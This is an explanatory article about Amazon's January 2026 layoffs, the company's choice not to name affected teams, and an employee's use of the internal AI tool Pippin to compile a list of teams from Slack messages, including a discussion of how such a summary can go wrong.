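# Amazon employees' anxiety over the January 2026 layoffs and the AI-generated list of affected teams

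## The January 2026 cuts and what employees were told

On 28 January 2026, Amazon told its staff that it was cutting about 16,000 corporate jobs. It had already cut about 14,000 in October 2025, and together the two rounds were the largest layoff in the company's history. Amazon did not say which teams would lose people. Employees shared news of the cuts on Slack, and one of them used Pippin, an AI tool used at Amazon, to turn colleagues' messages into a list of teams that seemed to be affected. Business Insider published an edited version of the list.

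Corporate jobs at Amazon are office jobs, such as software engineering, recruiting and management. Most of the company's about 1.57 million employees work in warehouses and delivery. Amazon last disclosed its number of corporate employees in early 2023, when it had around 350,000, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Roughly 50,000 work in the Seattle region, where Amazon has its main headquarters.

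Much of the reporting on the cuts concerns AWS and PXT. AWS (Amazon Web Services) is the cloud computing business, which rents out computing power and software over the internet. CRN's *AWS Layoffs Hit US And Canada Employees As Amazon Sheds 16,000 Jobs* calls it Amazon's most profitable asset. PXT (People eXperience and Technology) is the human resources division. Del Rey's *Amazon is planning a new wave of layoffs, sources say* (2025) reported that it has more than 10,000 staff worldwide, including a large recruiting team. Beth Galetti, the senior vice president who runs PXT, wrote both memos announcing the cuts.

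### October 2025: 14,000 jobs and a warning

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce. On 14 October, Del Rey reported in Fortune that Amazon was preparing to cut up to 15% of PXT and would probably cut other divisions too. His sources did not give a total or a date.

On Monday 27 October, Reuters put the planned cuts at up to 30,000 corporate jobs and mentioned PXT, devices and services, and operations, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Amazon targets as many as 30,000 corporate jobs, say sources* (2025). Bloomberg's *Amazon Plans to Cut Corporate Jobs Across Core Departments* (2025), published the same day, listed logistics, payments, video games and cloud computing. Together, the two stories covered a good part of the company. Reuters also reported that Amazon had asked managers of affected teams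 to attend training that Monday on how to talk to their staff, because email notices would start going out the next morning. Some managers presumably knew about the cuts a day before their staff did.

NDTV's *Some Amazon Employees Were Laid Off With Early-Morning Messages*, citing Business Insider, reports that thousands of employees woke to text messages on Tuesday 28 October. Amazon asked them in one text to check their personal or work email, and in another to contact a help desk about their employment status.

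Galetti's memo went out the same day, and Amazon published it on its website. She wrote that the overall reduction would be about 14,000 roles, after allowing for hiring in some areas, and that leaders would contact affected teams and individuals that day. Most affected employees would have 90 days to look for another job at Amazon. Those who did not find or want one would get severance pay and other help. GeekWire reports that Amazon estimated its severance costs for the round at about $1.8 billion, which works out to almost $130,000 a job.

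In the memo, Galetti also warned of further cuts, writing that in 2026 Amazon expected to keep hiring in key areas "while also finding additional places we can remove layers". She gave no number, month or division. But Reuters' figure of 30,000 was still circulating, and Amazon had so far accounted for less than half of it.

### The reports of 22 January

For most of the next three months, employees had little information beyond that sentence and what they heard from each other. An undated DNA India article, written before Amazon had announced anything, describes talk on employee forums of a new round of layoffs starting on 27 January, with another 16,000 jobs at risk. That number could have been worked out without an insider, by subtracting October's 14,000 from 30,000. The number was correct, and the date was off by one day.

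On Thursday 22 January, Reuters and Bloomberg both reported that the cuts would start the following week. Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon plans thousands more corporate job cuts next week, sources say* cited two anonymous sources, who expected about as many cuts as in October, possibly starting on Tuesday 27 January. They expected cuts in AWS, retail, Prime Video and PXT, but cautioned that Amazon's plans could change. Amazon declined to comment.

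Employees could now attach a week and four divisions to the rumour, but the divisions were so broad that belonging to one told a person little. PXT is the only one for which reporters had published both a size (more than 10,000 people) and a rate (cuts of up to 15%, in Del Rey's October article). Even at that rate, about 17 in every 20 people in PXT would keep their jobs, and a recruiter there could not tell from press coverage whether she would be one of them.

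Bloomberg's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the plans, that Amazon had let managers choose between making their cuts in October and waiting until the new year. A team that lost nobody in October might therefore have been safe all along, or its manager might have postponed the cuts. Its members could not tell which, and most of them probably did not know until 22 January that managers had been given a choice.

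Amazon had kept workers affected by the October cuts on the payroll for 90 days while they looked for other work. That period would end on Monday 26 January, according to Reuters, just as the new round was due to start.

### The Project Dawn invitation

On Tuesday 27 January Amazon announced that it would close its remaining Amazon Fresh grocery stores and Amazon Go markets. It did not disclose how many employees would lose their jobs as a result. Later that day some AWS employees received a calendar invitation about layoffs that Amazon had not yet confirmed.

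The calendar invitation had the subject line "Send Project Dawn email", according to the Business Insider report quoted in Briefly's *Some Amazon employees get 'Project Dawn' calendar invitation discussing upcoming job cuts*. It was set for 5 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday. Colleen Aubrey, a senior vice president at AWS, wrote the text, though an assistant appeared to have sent it. The event disappeared from calendars shortly afterwards. "Project Dawn" was apparently the internal code name for the cuts.

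Aubrey wrote that Amazon had already told affected employees in the US, Canada and Costa Rica that they had lost their jobs. Amazon had not yet told them, Reuters reported that evening in a story BNN Bloomberg ran as *Amazon bungles Wednesday layoff plan with misfired internal email* (2026). She also referred to a message from Galetti that had not gone out either, as far as Bloomberg could establish in *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026). The subject line suggests an ordinary slip, because it reads like a reminder to send an email the next morning. The draft seems to have been pasted in, and it would have been accurate if people had read it at the intended time.

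AWS staff who had received it compared notes on Slack, in messages that Reuters saw, and said the Wednesday meeting had been on their calendars only for a moment. Bloomberg's story was timestamped 7:13 p.m. in Seattle, so employees there had a night to think about it. They now had written evidence from one of their own executives that the layoffs were real and would probably come in the morning. They had also been told that notices had already gone out, when none had, so an AWS engineer in the US or Canada who had not received one could reasonably have concluded that she had kept her job.

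### Galetti's memo of 28 January

The official announcement came about nine hours after Bloomberg's story on the stray email. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) is timestamped 4:20 a.m. Seattle time. Early that morning, Amazon notified the employees who were losing their jobs, according to Nickelsburg's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (2026).

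In her memo, which Amazon again published, Galetti wrote that the reductions would affect approximately 16,000 roles. She presented them as the remainder of October's work, saying that many teams had settled their changes then and others "did not complete that work until now". That fits what Bloomberg's sources had described six days earlier.

The terms were close to October's. Most affected US employees would have 90 days to look for another role at Amazon, until 28 April if the period began that day. In other countries the timing would depend on local requirements. People who found no role, or chose not to look, would get severance pay, help finding a job elsewhere and, where applicable, health insurance benefits. Amazon would keep hiring in areas it considered strategic. Galetti added that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan", though every team would continue to make adjustments.

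The 16,000 jobs cut in January were about 4.6% of 350,000 corporate employees, or one in 22. The 30,000 jobs cut in both rounds were about 8.6%. GeekWire put the share at 8.5% in its preview of the January round. Reuters has generally written "nearly 10%", which looks like generous rounding, since it used the same base in October. The 350,000 figure is less reliable than the job counts because it was three years old by then, and Amazon had both hired and cut in the meantime. If the corporate workforce had shrunk to 300,000, the share would be exactly 10%. The 30,000 jobs were about 2% of Amazon's whole workforce, including warehouses. Amazon's previous record was the 27,000 corporate jobs it cut between late 2022 and early 2023.

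### What the announcement left out

Galetti's memo did not list the affected teams or break down the cuts by division or country. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026) that Amazon had not said which business units would lose jobs or where. Hallam (2026), in *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize*, found no detail on how deep the cuts would go in any unit.

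Asking did not help much. A spokesperson for Amazon Canada told CTV News that 16,000 was a global number and that she or he could not give figures for individual countries, as BNN Bloomberg noted above its copy of the Reuters story. That left Aubrey's mistaken email as the best indication staff had of which countries the cuts would reach. The following week AWS declined to tell CRN how many of its employees had lost their jobs, in what roles or in which parts of the business. The count for Washington state had to wait for a filing with the state's employment department. (In December 2026, in a much smaller round, Amazon did roughly the reverse. It confirmed cuts in Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources, as Betz (2026), in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*, reported, but gave no exact number beyond "fewer than 1,000", a gap also noted in KIRO 7's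 *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026).)

Galetti's company-wide memo in January also did not say when affected employees would be notified. In October, she had written that leaders would contact affected teams and individuals the same day, which gave everyone else a rough idea of when they could stop watching their inboxes. Employees may have heard the January schedule from their own managers.

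People who had lost their jobs gave better information about where the cuts had fallen. Reuters' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI* (2026) drew on messages and online posts from employees in several AWS units, Alexa, Prime Video, devices, advertising and last mile delivery, which brings parcels to the customer's door. AWS and Prime Video were among the four divisions Reuters had named on 22 January, but Alexa, devices and advertising were not, so being left out of the earlier report did not mean a team was safe.

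The figure of one in 22 was of limited use to individual employees because it was an average across the whole corporate workforce, and a given team could lose nobody or everybody. On the morning of 28 January, employees who had received no notice knew the total from Galetti and some of the broad divisions from the press, but Amazon had not told them which teams within those divisions were losing people or which of their colleagues had lost their jobs.

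## How an employee used an AI tool to list affected teams

The employee who used Pippin to list the affected teams posted the result on Slack for colleagues. The coverage does not give the employee's name, job or team.

The Hans India's *Amid Amazon's 16,000 Layoffs, Employee Uses AI Tool to Predict Who Might*, which draws on Business Insider, quotes the employee's post: "Used Pippin to help me parse conversations from today." The employee warned that the information "may not be 100 per cent accurate" and ended with "Take care, everyone!" "Help me" might mean that the employee chose the messages or corrected the output, or it might loosely mean that Pippin did the work.

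Briefly's *An Amazon employee used an AI tool to analyze potential teams affected* quotes Business Insider's own warning that the list was AI-generated, "appears to be based on internal Slack conversations" and might contain inaccuracies. The word "appears" suggests that Business Insider had the finished list and the employee's post, but not the messages that went into Pippin. Amazon did not respond when the outlet asked it to verify the list. Since Amazon was not naming affected teams to anyone that week, its silence is not evidence for or against any entry.

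Business Insider also edited the list for length and clarity, so its readers did not see exactly what colleagues saw on Slack. The edits may have shortened some entries and removed others.

Neither Briefly nor The Hans India dates the Slack post, but Wednesday 28 January is by far the most likely day. The employee referred to conversations "from today", and Amazon sent the layoff notices early that Wednesday. On Tuesday evening people could discuss the stray Project Dawn invitation, but nobody had received a notice yet. Thursday is possible, though the first rush of messages would have been a day old by then.

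### The teams on the list

According to Briefly, the Pippin list included these teams:

- Bedrock, an AWS service that gives customers access to AI models
- Redshift, the AWS data warehouse, which companies use to store and analyse large amounts of data
- ProServe, the AWS consulting arm
- the Prime subscription service
- Delivery Experience, which works on last-mile delivery
- various database and networking teams

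The Hans India also mentions Alexa, retail functions and "people experience groups", presumably meaning PXT.

The first five names on Briefly's list match, in the same order, the five groups that its summary says were the subject of internal layoff messages Business Insider reviewed separately. The summary may therefore have mixed up Business Insider's own reporting with the contents of the list. The Hans India also puts all five on the list, in slightly different words, so they probably were there. But both outlets were summarising the same article and could easily have made the same mistake.

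Briefly's summary also presents all of these teams as parts of AWS, although Prime and Delivery Experience are not. The Hans India seems to have changed Delivery Experience to "delivery operations", which sounds like a much larger part of Amazon. These are ordinary slips in condensing a news story, but both publications were working from a short list that Business Insider had already tidied up, while the employee was condensing raw chat.

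### What Pippin is

The Hans India writes that Amazon staff commonly use Pippin to draft, summarise and review documents. People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates* describes Pippin as a tool that "converts ideas into technical designs", citing an internal document that Business Insider had seen. In an undated job advertisement, Amazon calls it an "AI-assisted design and planning tool" for the people who build its software.

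These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A technical design is usually a document in which engineers set out what they intend to build and how, for colleagues to read and criticise. A tool for producing such documents has to draft, summarise and review text, so it can also summarise text unrelated to software, including several hours of colleagues' messages about layoffs.

The group behind Pippin is StoreGen, which helps teams in Amazon's retail business work with AI. A speaker at re:Invent 2025, the annual AWS conference, introduced StoreGen as an AI startup inside Amazon, according to an automatically generated write-up of the talk on DEV Community, a site for programmers. According to the talk, developers spend only 30% of their time coding and the rest on documentation, meetings and managing tickets. That would explain why a company might want an AI tool for documents as well as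 one for code.

The employee did not build the tool, Pippin, contrary to some coverage. Amazon advertised for a manager who would hire a new team of engineers to keep Pippin running and would move users to it from Quip, a shared-document editor that Amazon was retiring. Amazon puts Quip's daily users at 384,000, more than the 350,000 corporate employees it last disclosed, so either the workforce figure is out of date or many Quip users are not corporate employees. The advertisement does not include how many people used Pippin before the move. It is also undated, so it does not show whether the move came before or after January 2026.

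The employee may have had little choice but to use an internal tool. For security reasons, Amazon does not let its staff use outside ones such as ChatGPT, according to Big Technology, a tech industry newsletter.

### How the messages reached Pippin

None of the accounts explains how the employee got the Slack messages into Pippin. The Hans India reports that the tool scanned conversations across Amazon's Slack channels, which suggests that Pippin was connected to Slack and could search it. But the employee wrote that Pippin helped "parse conversations", which could also mean that the employee copied messages from Slack and pasted them into a document.

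People Matters reports that Amazon's AI Teammate connects to workplace systems and analyses chats, documents and tickets, and that more than 700 teams use it or similar tools. The article describes Pippin separately and does not mention chat there. That makes copying and pasting somewhat more likely, but the evidence is weak because a one-line description leaves out most of a tool's features.

The accounts also leave out which channels the messages came from, how many there were and what the employee asked Pippin to do. The channels matter because Slack channels can be restricted to members, so an employee can read only some of them. A person who followed mostly AWS channels would have ended up with a list of mostly AWS teams, wherever the cuts fell.

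The prompt (the instruction the user gives the tool) matters at least as much. "List every team mentioned in these messages" and "List the teams where somebody reports losing their job" would produce different lists from the same conversations. A team could appear on the first list because a member asked whether it was safe.

### A compilation, not a forecast

The Hans India's headline says the employee used AI to "predict who might be next", and the article describes a search for patterns and signals that could point to teams at risk. That would have been a different task from listing affected teams.

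On 20 January, someone could have forecast the cuts by noting which teams had lost nobody in October, which had the most layers of management and which had stopped hiring, and then giving each team a probability of layoffs. If she gave Redshift a 40% chance, nobody could check that forecast until Amazon sent out the notices. Even then, one team's result would be weak evidence of her accuracy, because a 40% forecast is compatible with either outcome. She would need to have made forecasts for many teams, and if they were accurate, roughly four in ten of the teams she had put at 40% would have lost people.

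A compilation gathers people's reports of something that has already happened. If three engineers write on Slack that they lost their jobs on the Redshift team that morning, someone who adds Redshift to a list isn't predicting anything. Anyone who doubts the entry can check the messages or ask the engineers. The entry is wrong if the engineers were wrong or if the person who made the list misread their messages.

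The employee described something much closer to a compilation. The conversations were "from today", and the cuts were under way. Galetti's memo, which Amazon (2026) published, also referred to "the reductions we are making today". Reuters reporters did much the same work by hand when they gathered employees' messages and posts.

Colleagues discussing layoffs also pass on rumours about who will be next, so a list that includes those rumours contains some forecasts. People on Slack made those forecasts, and Pippin only repeated them. The employee may also have asked Pippin to guess which teams were in danger, though nothing in the post suggests this.

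Whether the list was a compilation or a forecast would have mattered to anyone reading it on Wednesday. Suppose a Redshift engineer had received no notice by the afternoon and then saw her team on the list. If it was a compilation, some of her colleagues had probably lost their jobs that morning and the lack of a notice was fairly good news for her, but if she took it for a forecast, she would have thought her notice might still be coming.

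### How a language model turns chat into a list

Pippin presumably runs on a large language model, as tools that draft and summarise text now generally do, though the coverage does not identify the model. A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Here the text would contain the employee's instruction followed by the Slack messages. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the list is complete.

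A person doing the same job would probably collect the messages, mark the team names, merge the duplicates and then write a summary. A model can produce the list without visibly taking these steps one by one, but the list is good only if the model has in effect done them all.

The model works from the messages it is given, and there could have been many. If one in ten of the 16,000 people affected had posted a single 25-word message, the total would have been 40,000 words, or roughly 53,000 tokens, which many current models can process at once. A tool with a lower limit may drop some of the text, or split it into batches, summarise each batch and then summarise the summaries. Batches make duplicate reports harder to catch, because the copies may end up in different batches.

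**Recognising team names.** Many of Amazon's names are also ordinary words. Bedrock is a kind of rock and redshift is a term from astronomy, but both will also have appeared in a model's training data as AWS products, and the model can usually identify the right meaning from the rest of the sentence. Small internal teams are harder to recognise because their names may never have appeared in public, which leaves the conversation as the only source of context.

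Different names for the same team, such as "ProServe", "Professional Services" and "the AWS consultants", should become one entry. If the model lists them separately, the cuts look wider than they were. The model can also merge too much. It might turn a message about one group within Redshift into an entry for all of Redshift, and readers couldn't tell that most of the team was untouched.

To summarise a conversation as a list, the model has to leave out most of the words, and the easiest to lose are those that show who reported something and how sure they were. For example, "My old manager thinks Alexa got hit, not confirmed" becomes "Alexa". The model could have kept the doubt if prompted to, but a plain list of names has no obvious place for it.

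A model can add information as well as lose it. After writing the names of several AWS database products, it will give a fairly high probability to the name of another, because such names often appear together in its training data. If no message mentioned that product, the entry is invented, but it looks exactly like the others. The best protection is to ask for the original message next to each team name and then check that the message exists.

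It is unknown how often Pippin made such mistakes in January 2026. Big Technology found that even Amazon employees who were enthusiastic about generative AI called Cedric, another internal AI tool, and others like it "comically inadequate". One person at AWS told the newsletter that "it has yet to return a single correct answer to me". These complaints don't show how often the tools failed, because people mostly complain about a tool when it fails. Finding team names in a text is also easier than answering a question about Amazon's systems, because the names are in the text.

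### Five invented messages

A small example shows how these errors combine. The messages below are invented, and so are the teams Harbor, Lantern and Orchard.

| Message | What a careful reader could conclude |
|---|---|
| "Got my email at 5:10. I was on Harbor storage." | One person in Harbor's storage group has lost a job |
| "A friend in finance says Lantern will be gone by Friday." | Somebody outside Lantern expects cuts there |
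| "From another channel: someone on Harbor storage got the email just after 5." | Probably nothing new |
| "DX lost half its people." | A team with the initials DX has shrunk, if the writer is right |
| "Does anyone know if Orchard is safe?" | Somebody is worried about Orchard |

The first message is the best evidence of the five, and "Harbor" would be a reasonable entry, though vaguer than the message. One person in the storage group has lost a job, but readers of the list would learn only that something has happened at Harbor, which might have 20 people or 2,000.

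The repost could make that evidence look stronger than it is. If it had copied the original word for word, the model would probably have treated the two as duplicates. But it was a paraphrase, and "just after 5" could describe either the email that arrived at 5:10 or one sent to another person. If the model counts reports, it would now count two for Harbor. On a day when so many people are passing on news, one person's notice could appear in a dozen channels by lunchtime.

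Lantern is on the list because of a rumour about cuts on Friday. The friend in finance may have seen a plan or may be guessing. Once the model has shortened the message to "Lantern", the entry reads as if the cuts had already happened. A compilation can therefore include a forecast even if nobody asked for one.

"DX" could mean Delivery Experience or developer experience, a common name for teams that make tools for programmers. It would be safer for a model to keep the initials or give both meanings, but it might write "Delivery Experience" because somebody had mentioned last-mile delivery a few messages earlier. That would make the list easier to read, but if the guess was wrong, the list would attribute the layoffs of half a team to the wrong part of the company.

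The message about Orchard contains no news. But if the employee had asked for every team mentioned, the model would have been right to include Orchard. Colleagues would make the error later, when they mistook the list for one of teams that were losing people. Somebody at Orchard might then post that the team was on the list, and anyone who ran the conversation through Pippin again would find what looked like a new report.

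Five messages could produce a list of four teams: Harbor, Lantern, Delivery Experience (DX) and Orchard. Only Harbor has a first-hand report behind it. A more cautious prompt might have produced "Harbor storage: one person, first-hand; DX: half the team, meaning unclear; Lantern: rumour only" and left out Orchard. That version is less tidy but much more useful, and the same model could probably have written either.

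The Pippin list may not have contained any of these errors. With hundreds of messages, many teams would have had several first-hand reports, so a mistake about one message would have made little difference to their entries. Entries based on only one or two messages would have been most at risk, and a reader cannot identify them from a plain list.

### The AWS cuts of July 2025

Amazon employees had lacked this kind of information before. On 17 July 2025, a month after Jassy's message about AI, Amazon cut jobs at AWS. Entrepreneur India's *Amazon Trims AWS Workforce Amid AI-Driven Restructuring* (2025) reported that the company confirmed the cuts but declined to give an exact number. The training and certification group was among the teams affected. TechRepublic's *Amazon's AI Revolution Leaves Some AWS Workers Behind* (2025) found that marketing and outreach roles were most affected, and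 cited Reuters for an estimate that the cuts could affect hundreds of people.

Those details came from anonymous sources and from internal communications that journalists had seen. The coverage does not mention an AI tool, and people could manage without one, because a few hundred job losses in one division produce little enough chat to read over lunch. The 40,000 words in the January estimate would take nearly three hours to read at an ordinary speed, with more arriving all the time. Pippin gave the employee only information that colleagues had already posted, but it may have made compiling the list quick enough to be worth doing.

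Some employees laid off in July reported suddenly losing access to Amazon's systems, according to Entrepreneur India. People who lose access to Slack cannot post there about their own layoff notices, so their colleagues have to do it for them. If that happened to many people in January, a large share of the messages that the employee gave to Pippin would have been second-hand.

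## Amazon's case for announcing a total without naming teams

Amazon publicly explained why it was cutting jobs, but it does not appear to have explained why it didn't name the affected teams. Neither of Galetti's memos gives a reason. Dailyfly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs* reports that when a reporter asked how many of the 16,000 jobs were in the Seattle area, a spokesperson replied "We aren't breaking down by city" and referred the reporter to Galetti's letter. Most of the case for the policy therefore has to come from Amazon's account of the restructuring and Jassy's writing about earlier layoffs.

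### A restructuring decided team by team

Galetti gave the fullest account of Amazon's reasoning in her October memo, which Amazon published. She wrote that Amazon wanted to operate "like the world's largest startup", with fewer layers of management, less bureaucracy and more ownership, and to move resources to its biggest bets. She expected people to ask why a company that was doing well would cut jobs, and answered that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be leaner to keep up.

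In an interview that Nickelsburg quotes, Jassy said that staff held "the pre-meeting for the pre-meeting for the meeting" and no longer brought recommendations because they knew the real decision was three meetings away. He also said that Amazon was not replacing the people it laid off with AI. That is compatible with Galetti's memo, where AI is a reason to hurry, but harder to reconcile with Jassy's June 2025 forecast that AI would shrink the corporate workforce.

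Cuts that remove layers of management are hard to describe as a list of teams. Suppose a division has 4,096 engineers in teams of four, each with a manager, and every four managers report to another manager, up to a single head. The division has 1,365 managers in six layers. If the company doubles the number of people who report to each manager, it needs only 585 managers in four layers, and 780 managers lose their jobs. Every engineer stays, but the 1,024 teams merge in pairs, so a complete list of affected teams would include all of them.

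The January cuts went beyond removing layers of management. CRN found in a Washington state filing that some of the largest reductions there were among software development engineers at three grades, who mostly write code and manage nobody. Many of the "managers" in the filing managed products, projects or programs, and people in those jobs often have no staff either. Removing layers may explain part of the 16,000 job cuts, but if a team lost four of its ten engineers, Amazon could have named that team without naming everyone else.

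Galetti also said in her October memo that leaders would speak to the affected teams and individuals, while she gave "the broader context". A Redshift engineer would hear about Redshift from someone who knew the team and could answer questions. That is a reasonable way to run a layoff in a company of Amazon's size, and a company-wide list would add little for the engineer if her manager did tell her.

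Amazon's help, such as the 90-day job search and severance pay, also went to individuals. Galetti had promised in October that recruiters would prioritize internal candidates. Amazon kept hiring in some areas while it cut others, so a team could lose two people in January and advertise a vacancy in February. If Amazon had published that team's name, some people looking for a new role might have avoided the vacancy.

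### What executives told their own divisions

For example, in an October memo, Roy, a vice president in the devices division, told the OS & Services organisation that it was losing some roles after "a hard look at our level of investment for various programs", according to Briefly's *Amazon VP tells remaining workers to 'lean in on AI'*. Staff there learned from the memo that the cuts had reached their part of Amazon, which they could not have learned from Galetti. An employee then posted the memo on Slack, so people outside the organisation may have read it too.

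The AWS memo in January was less specific. Prasad Kalyanaraman, vice president of AWS infrastructure, wrote it with Colleen Aubrey, whose Project Dawn invitation had revealed the cuts a day early. They attributed the decisions to the same startup ambition, which meant "doubling down on a culture of ownership, speed, and experimentation". They wrote that AWS had finished notifying affected colleagues in the US and Canada. Elsewhere it was following local processes, which might take longer and include consulting employee representatives. Amazon confirmed to CRN that the memo was genuine.

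An AWS engineer in Seattle who had received no notice could now be fairly confident that she was not part of this round of layoffs, but she still did not know which AWS teams had shrunk. AWS had refused to give CRN a breakdown, and CRN reports no reason. AWS's business ranges from data storage to consulting, so a memo to all its staff was not much more specific about individual teams than Galetti's. Individual managers may have told their teams more.

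### How Jassy defended the method in 2022 and 2023

During earlier layoffs, Jassy had written more openly about how Amazon would announce them. In November 2022, he promised in *A note from CEO Andy Jassy about role eliminations* to tell affected employees directly before making broad announcements inside or outside the company.

In January 2023, Jassy wrote in *Update from CEO Andy Jassy on role eliminations* that Amazon typically waited to announce job cuts until it could speak to the people directly affected. He announced these cuts earlier because an employee had leaked the plan and he wanted staff to hear the details from him. He gave a total of just over 18,000 jobs, most of them in Stores and PXT, before the notices began on 18 January.

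The method did not always keep colleagues informed. The Star's *After layoffs, ex-Amazon workers wonder about 'Earth's Best Employer'* describes a former employee who got a meeting reminder four days after losing their job in the January 2023 round, apparently because word had not spread. Amazon responded to employees' concerns by saying it had prioritised clarity and getting information to affected employees as quickly as possible, and had notified everyone affected in the US, Canada and Costa Rica on the same day. This response did not address how remaining colleagues were informed.

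In *Update from CEO Andy Jassy on Amazon's operating plan* that March, Jassy announced about 9,000 more job cuts, mostly in AWS, PXT, Advertising and Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service. The teams had not yet decided exactly which jobs to cut and expected to need until mid to late April. He told staff anyway so they would have the information as soon as possible.

Jassy's principle was about who should hear first. He was willing to set it aside, and it did not stop him from naming divisions. Amazon also named parts of the company in later, smaller rounds. In July 2026 it confirmed cuts in its AGI (artificial general intelligence) organisation, which builds large AI models (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). In October it confirmed cuts in its retail unit, including in customer service, selling partner support and retail engineering (Bishop, 2026,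 *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*). In December a spokesperson described the latest round to KIRO 7 as a "relatively small number of roles".

| Round | Jobs cut, as announced or confirmed | Parts of Amazon named |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | No total | Devices, Books, PXT, Stores |
| January 2023 | Just over 18,000, including November's | Mostly Stores and PXT |
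| March 2023 | About 9,000 | Mostly AWS, PXT, Advertising and Twitch |
| July 2025 | No total | AWS |
| October 2025 | About 14,000 | None |
| January 2026 | About 16,000 | None |
| July 2026 | No total | AGI organisation |
| October 2026 | Hundreds | Retail |
| December 2026 | Hundreds | Kindle, books, Amazon Business, human resources |

The two rounds announced without team names may have been so widespread that a list would have included nearly every division and told employees little. Employees' posts in January 2026 did come from many parts of the company. But several teams lost people in January 2023 too, and Jassy still named the two divisions with the most losses. Galetti could have done the same, or given the number of losses in each division.

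### What the law required

Amazon's silence about teams was almost certainly lawful in the US. The federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), a layoff is large enough if, within 30 days, at least 500 people lose their jobs at one site, or at least 50 do and they make up at least 33% of its staff. Part-time employees do not count towards these thresholds.

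The notice goes to the employees who can expect to lose their jobs, or to their union if they have one. It also goes to a state agency and to the chief elected official of the local government, such as a mayor. Employees who are keeping their jobs have no right to the notice.

The layoff notices an employer must send do not have to name teams. The employer must tell an employee without a union whether the layoff is permanent, when it will start, when she will leave and whom to call. It must also tell her whether she has "bumping rights", which let a longer-serving employee take a junior colleague's job. It must give the state the address of the site, the affected job titles and the number of people affected in each, although it can send a shorter notice and keep the job titles on file.

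Whether a company must give notice can depend on whether it shuts down a whole team. Closing an "operating unit", such as a distinct product group at one site, counts as a plant closing under the rules if at least 50 people lose their jobs. Even then, the notice must name the site but doesn't have to name the unit.

WARN's 60 days' notice must come before the day an employee leaves the company. An employer can therefore tell the employee, her colleagues and the press on the same morning, as long as she stays on the payroll for at least 60 more days. In its Washington filing, which Dailyfly quotes, Amazon promised at least 90 days' notice, with departures from late April to late June. These appear to be the same 90 days that Galetti offered for an internal job search, so where WARN applied, Amazon was required to give 60 of them and chose to add the other 30 and the severance package.

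Washington state had a stricter law, in force since 27 July 2025. It required employers with 50 or more full-time employees to give the titles of the affected jobs and the names of the people in them, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 5525* (2025). Employers had to send those names to every affected employee as well as to the state until March 2026, when the governor signed an amendment that removed them from employees' notices. The Washington Employment Security Department's *Gov. Ferguson signs updated mass layoff notice requirements into law* presents the change as a privacy measure. Employers must still give affected employees the job titles and send the names to the state and any union, according to Seyfarth's *Workforce Reductions in Washington* (2026), a law firm's summary.

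In January 2026, then, a laid-off engineer in Seattle should have received the names of everyone else in the Washington notice. With about 2,200 names and a staff directory, she could have identified many of the affected teams more reliably than anyone could from chat. It is unclear whether Amazon gave employees the names. TelecomLive's *Amazon layoffs* quotes the company's letter to the state, which cited both laws but referred to "any possible obligation" under them. The state posts notices online without employees' details, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*.

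In Europe, employers often have to consult as well as notify. A 1998 EU directive requires an employer considering collective redundancies to consult workers' representatives in good time and give them the reasons, the numbers and the categories of workers concerned. The UK has a similar rule for employers that propose at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days. Consultation must begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more. Representatives need a chance to influence the plan, so the employer should not present it as settled. Neither set of rules requires an employer to publish a list of teams.

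### Reasons an employer could give

Amazon did not offer any of the following reasons for leaving out the teams in January 2026, but an employer in its position could.

One reason for not naming teams is that people should hear about their own jobs before their colleagues do, which was Jassy's principle in 2022. If Amazon had named a team of six an hour before sending the notices, its members would have spent that hour guessing who had lost their jobs. This is a good reason for saying nothing on the night of 27 January, and perhaps for a day afterwards, but it does not explain why AWS refused to answer CRN the following week, when the US and Canadian notices were complete.

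The Project Dawn invitation weakened this reason a little, because AWS staff already knew on Tuesday evening that layoffs were coming. Jassy had responded to the 2023 leak by announcing early and naming two divisions. But in January 2026 the notices were only hours away, so an early announcement would have given employees at most one extra night's notice.

Consultation abroad, which the AWS memo mentions, is a real constraint. If a database team has 30 people in Seattle and 15 in Dublin, and Amazon announces that the team is shrinking, the Dublin staff may reasonably suspect that it has already decided about them too. But this doesn't justify withholding the name of a team whose members all work in the US. In January 2023 Jassy named Stores and PXT while promising to communicate with European representative bodies later, so he evidently thought naming whole divisions was compatible with consultation.

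An employer might also leave teams unnamed because it is still deciding which jobs to cut. That probably applied to some jobs outside North America, but Galetti wrote that the teams that had not finished in October had now completed their work. In March 2023, Jassy named four divisions even though their managers were still choosing which jobs to cut.

The concern that naming a team would affect everyone on it is harder to dismiss. Suppose a product team of 40 loses three people. Recruiters may start calling the other 37, and customers may ask whether the product has a future. Companies that keep their data in Redshift, for example, would want to know whether Amazon was losing interest in it. Publishing the number with the name would help, since "three of 40" is much less alarming than the name alone.

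This concern applies more to small teams than to whole divisions, because naming a division reveals little about any one person. It may explain why Amazon did not name Redshift, but it is a poor reason for not naming AWS. Amazon also named its AGI organisation in July 2026 without saying how many jobs it was cutting there, though the spokesperson said the cuts affected only "some roles within parts of" it.

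The press published team names even though Amazon did not release them. Briefly's summary of the Pippin list includes team names but no numbers. Amazon did not verify the list, so any team included by mistake stayed on it.

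## What employees said about anxiety, workload and morale

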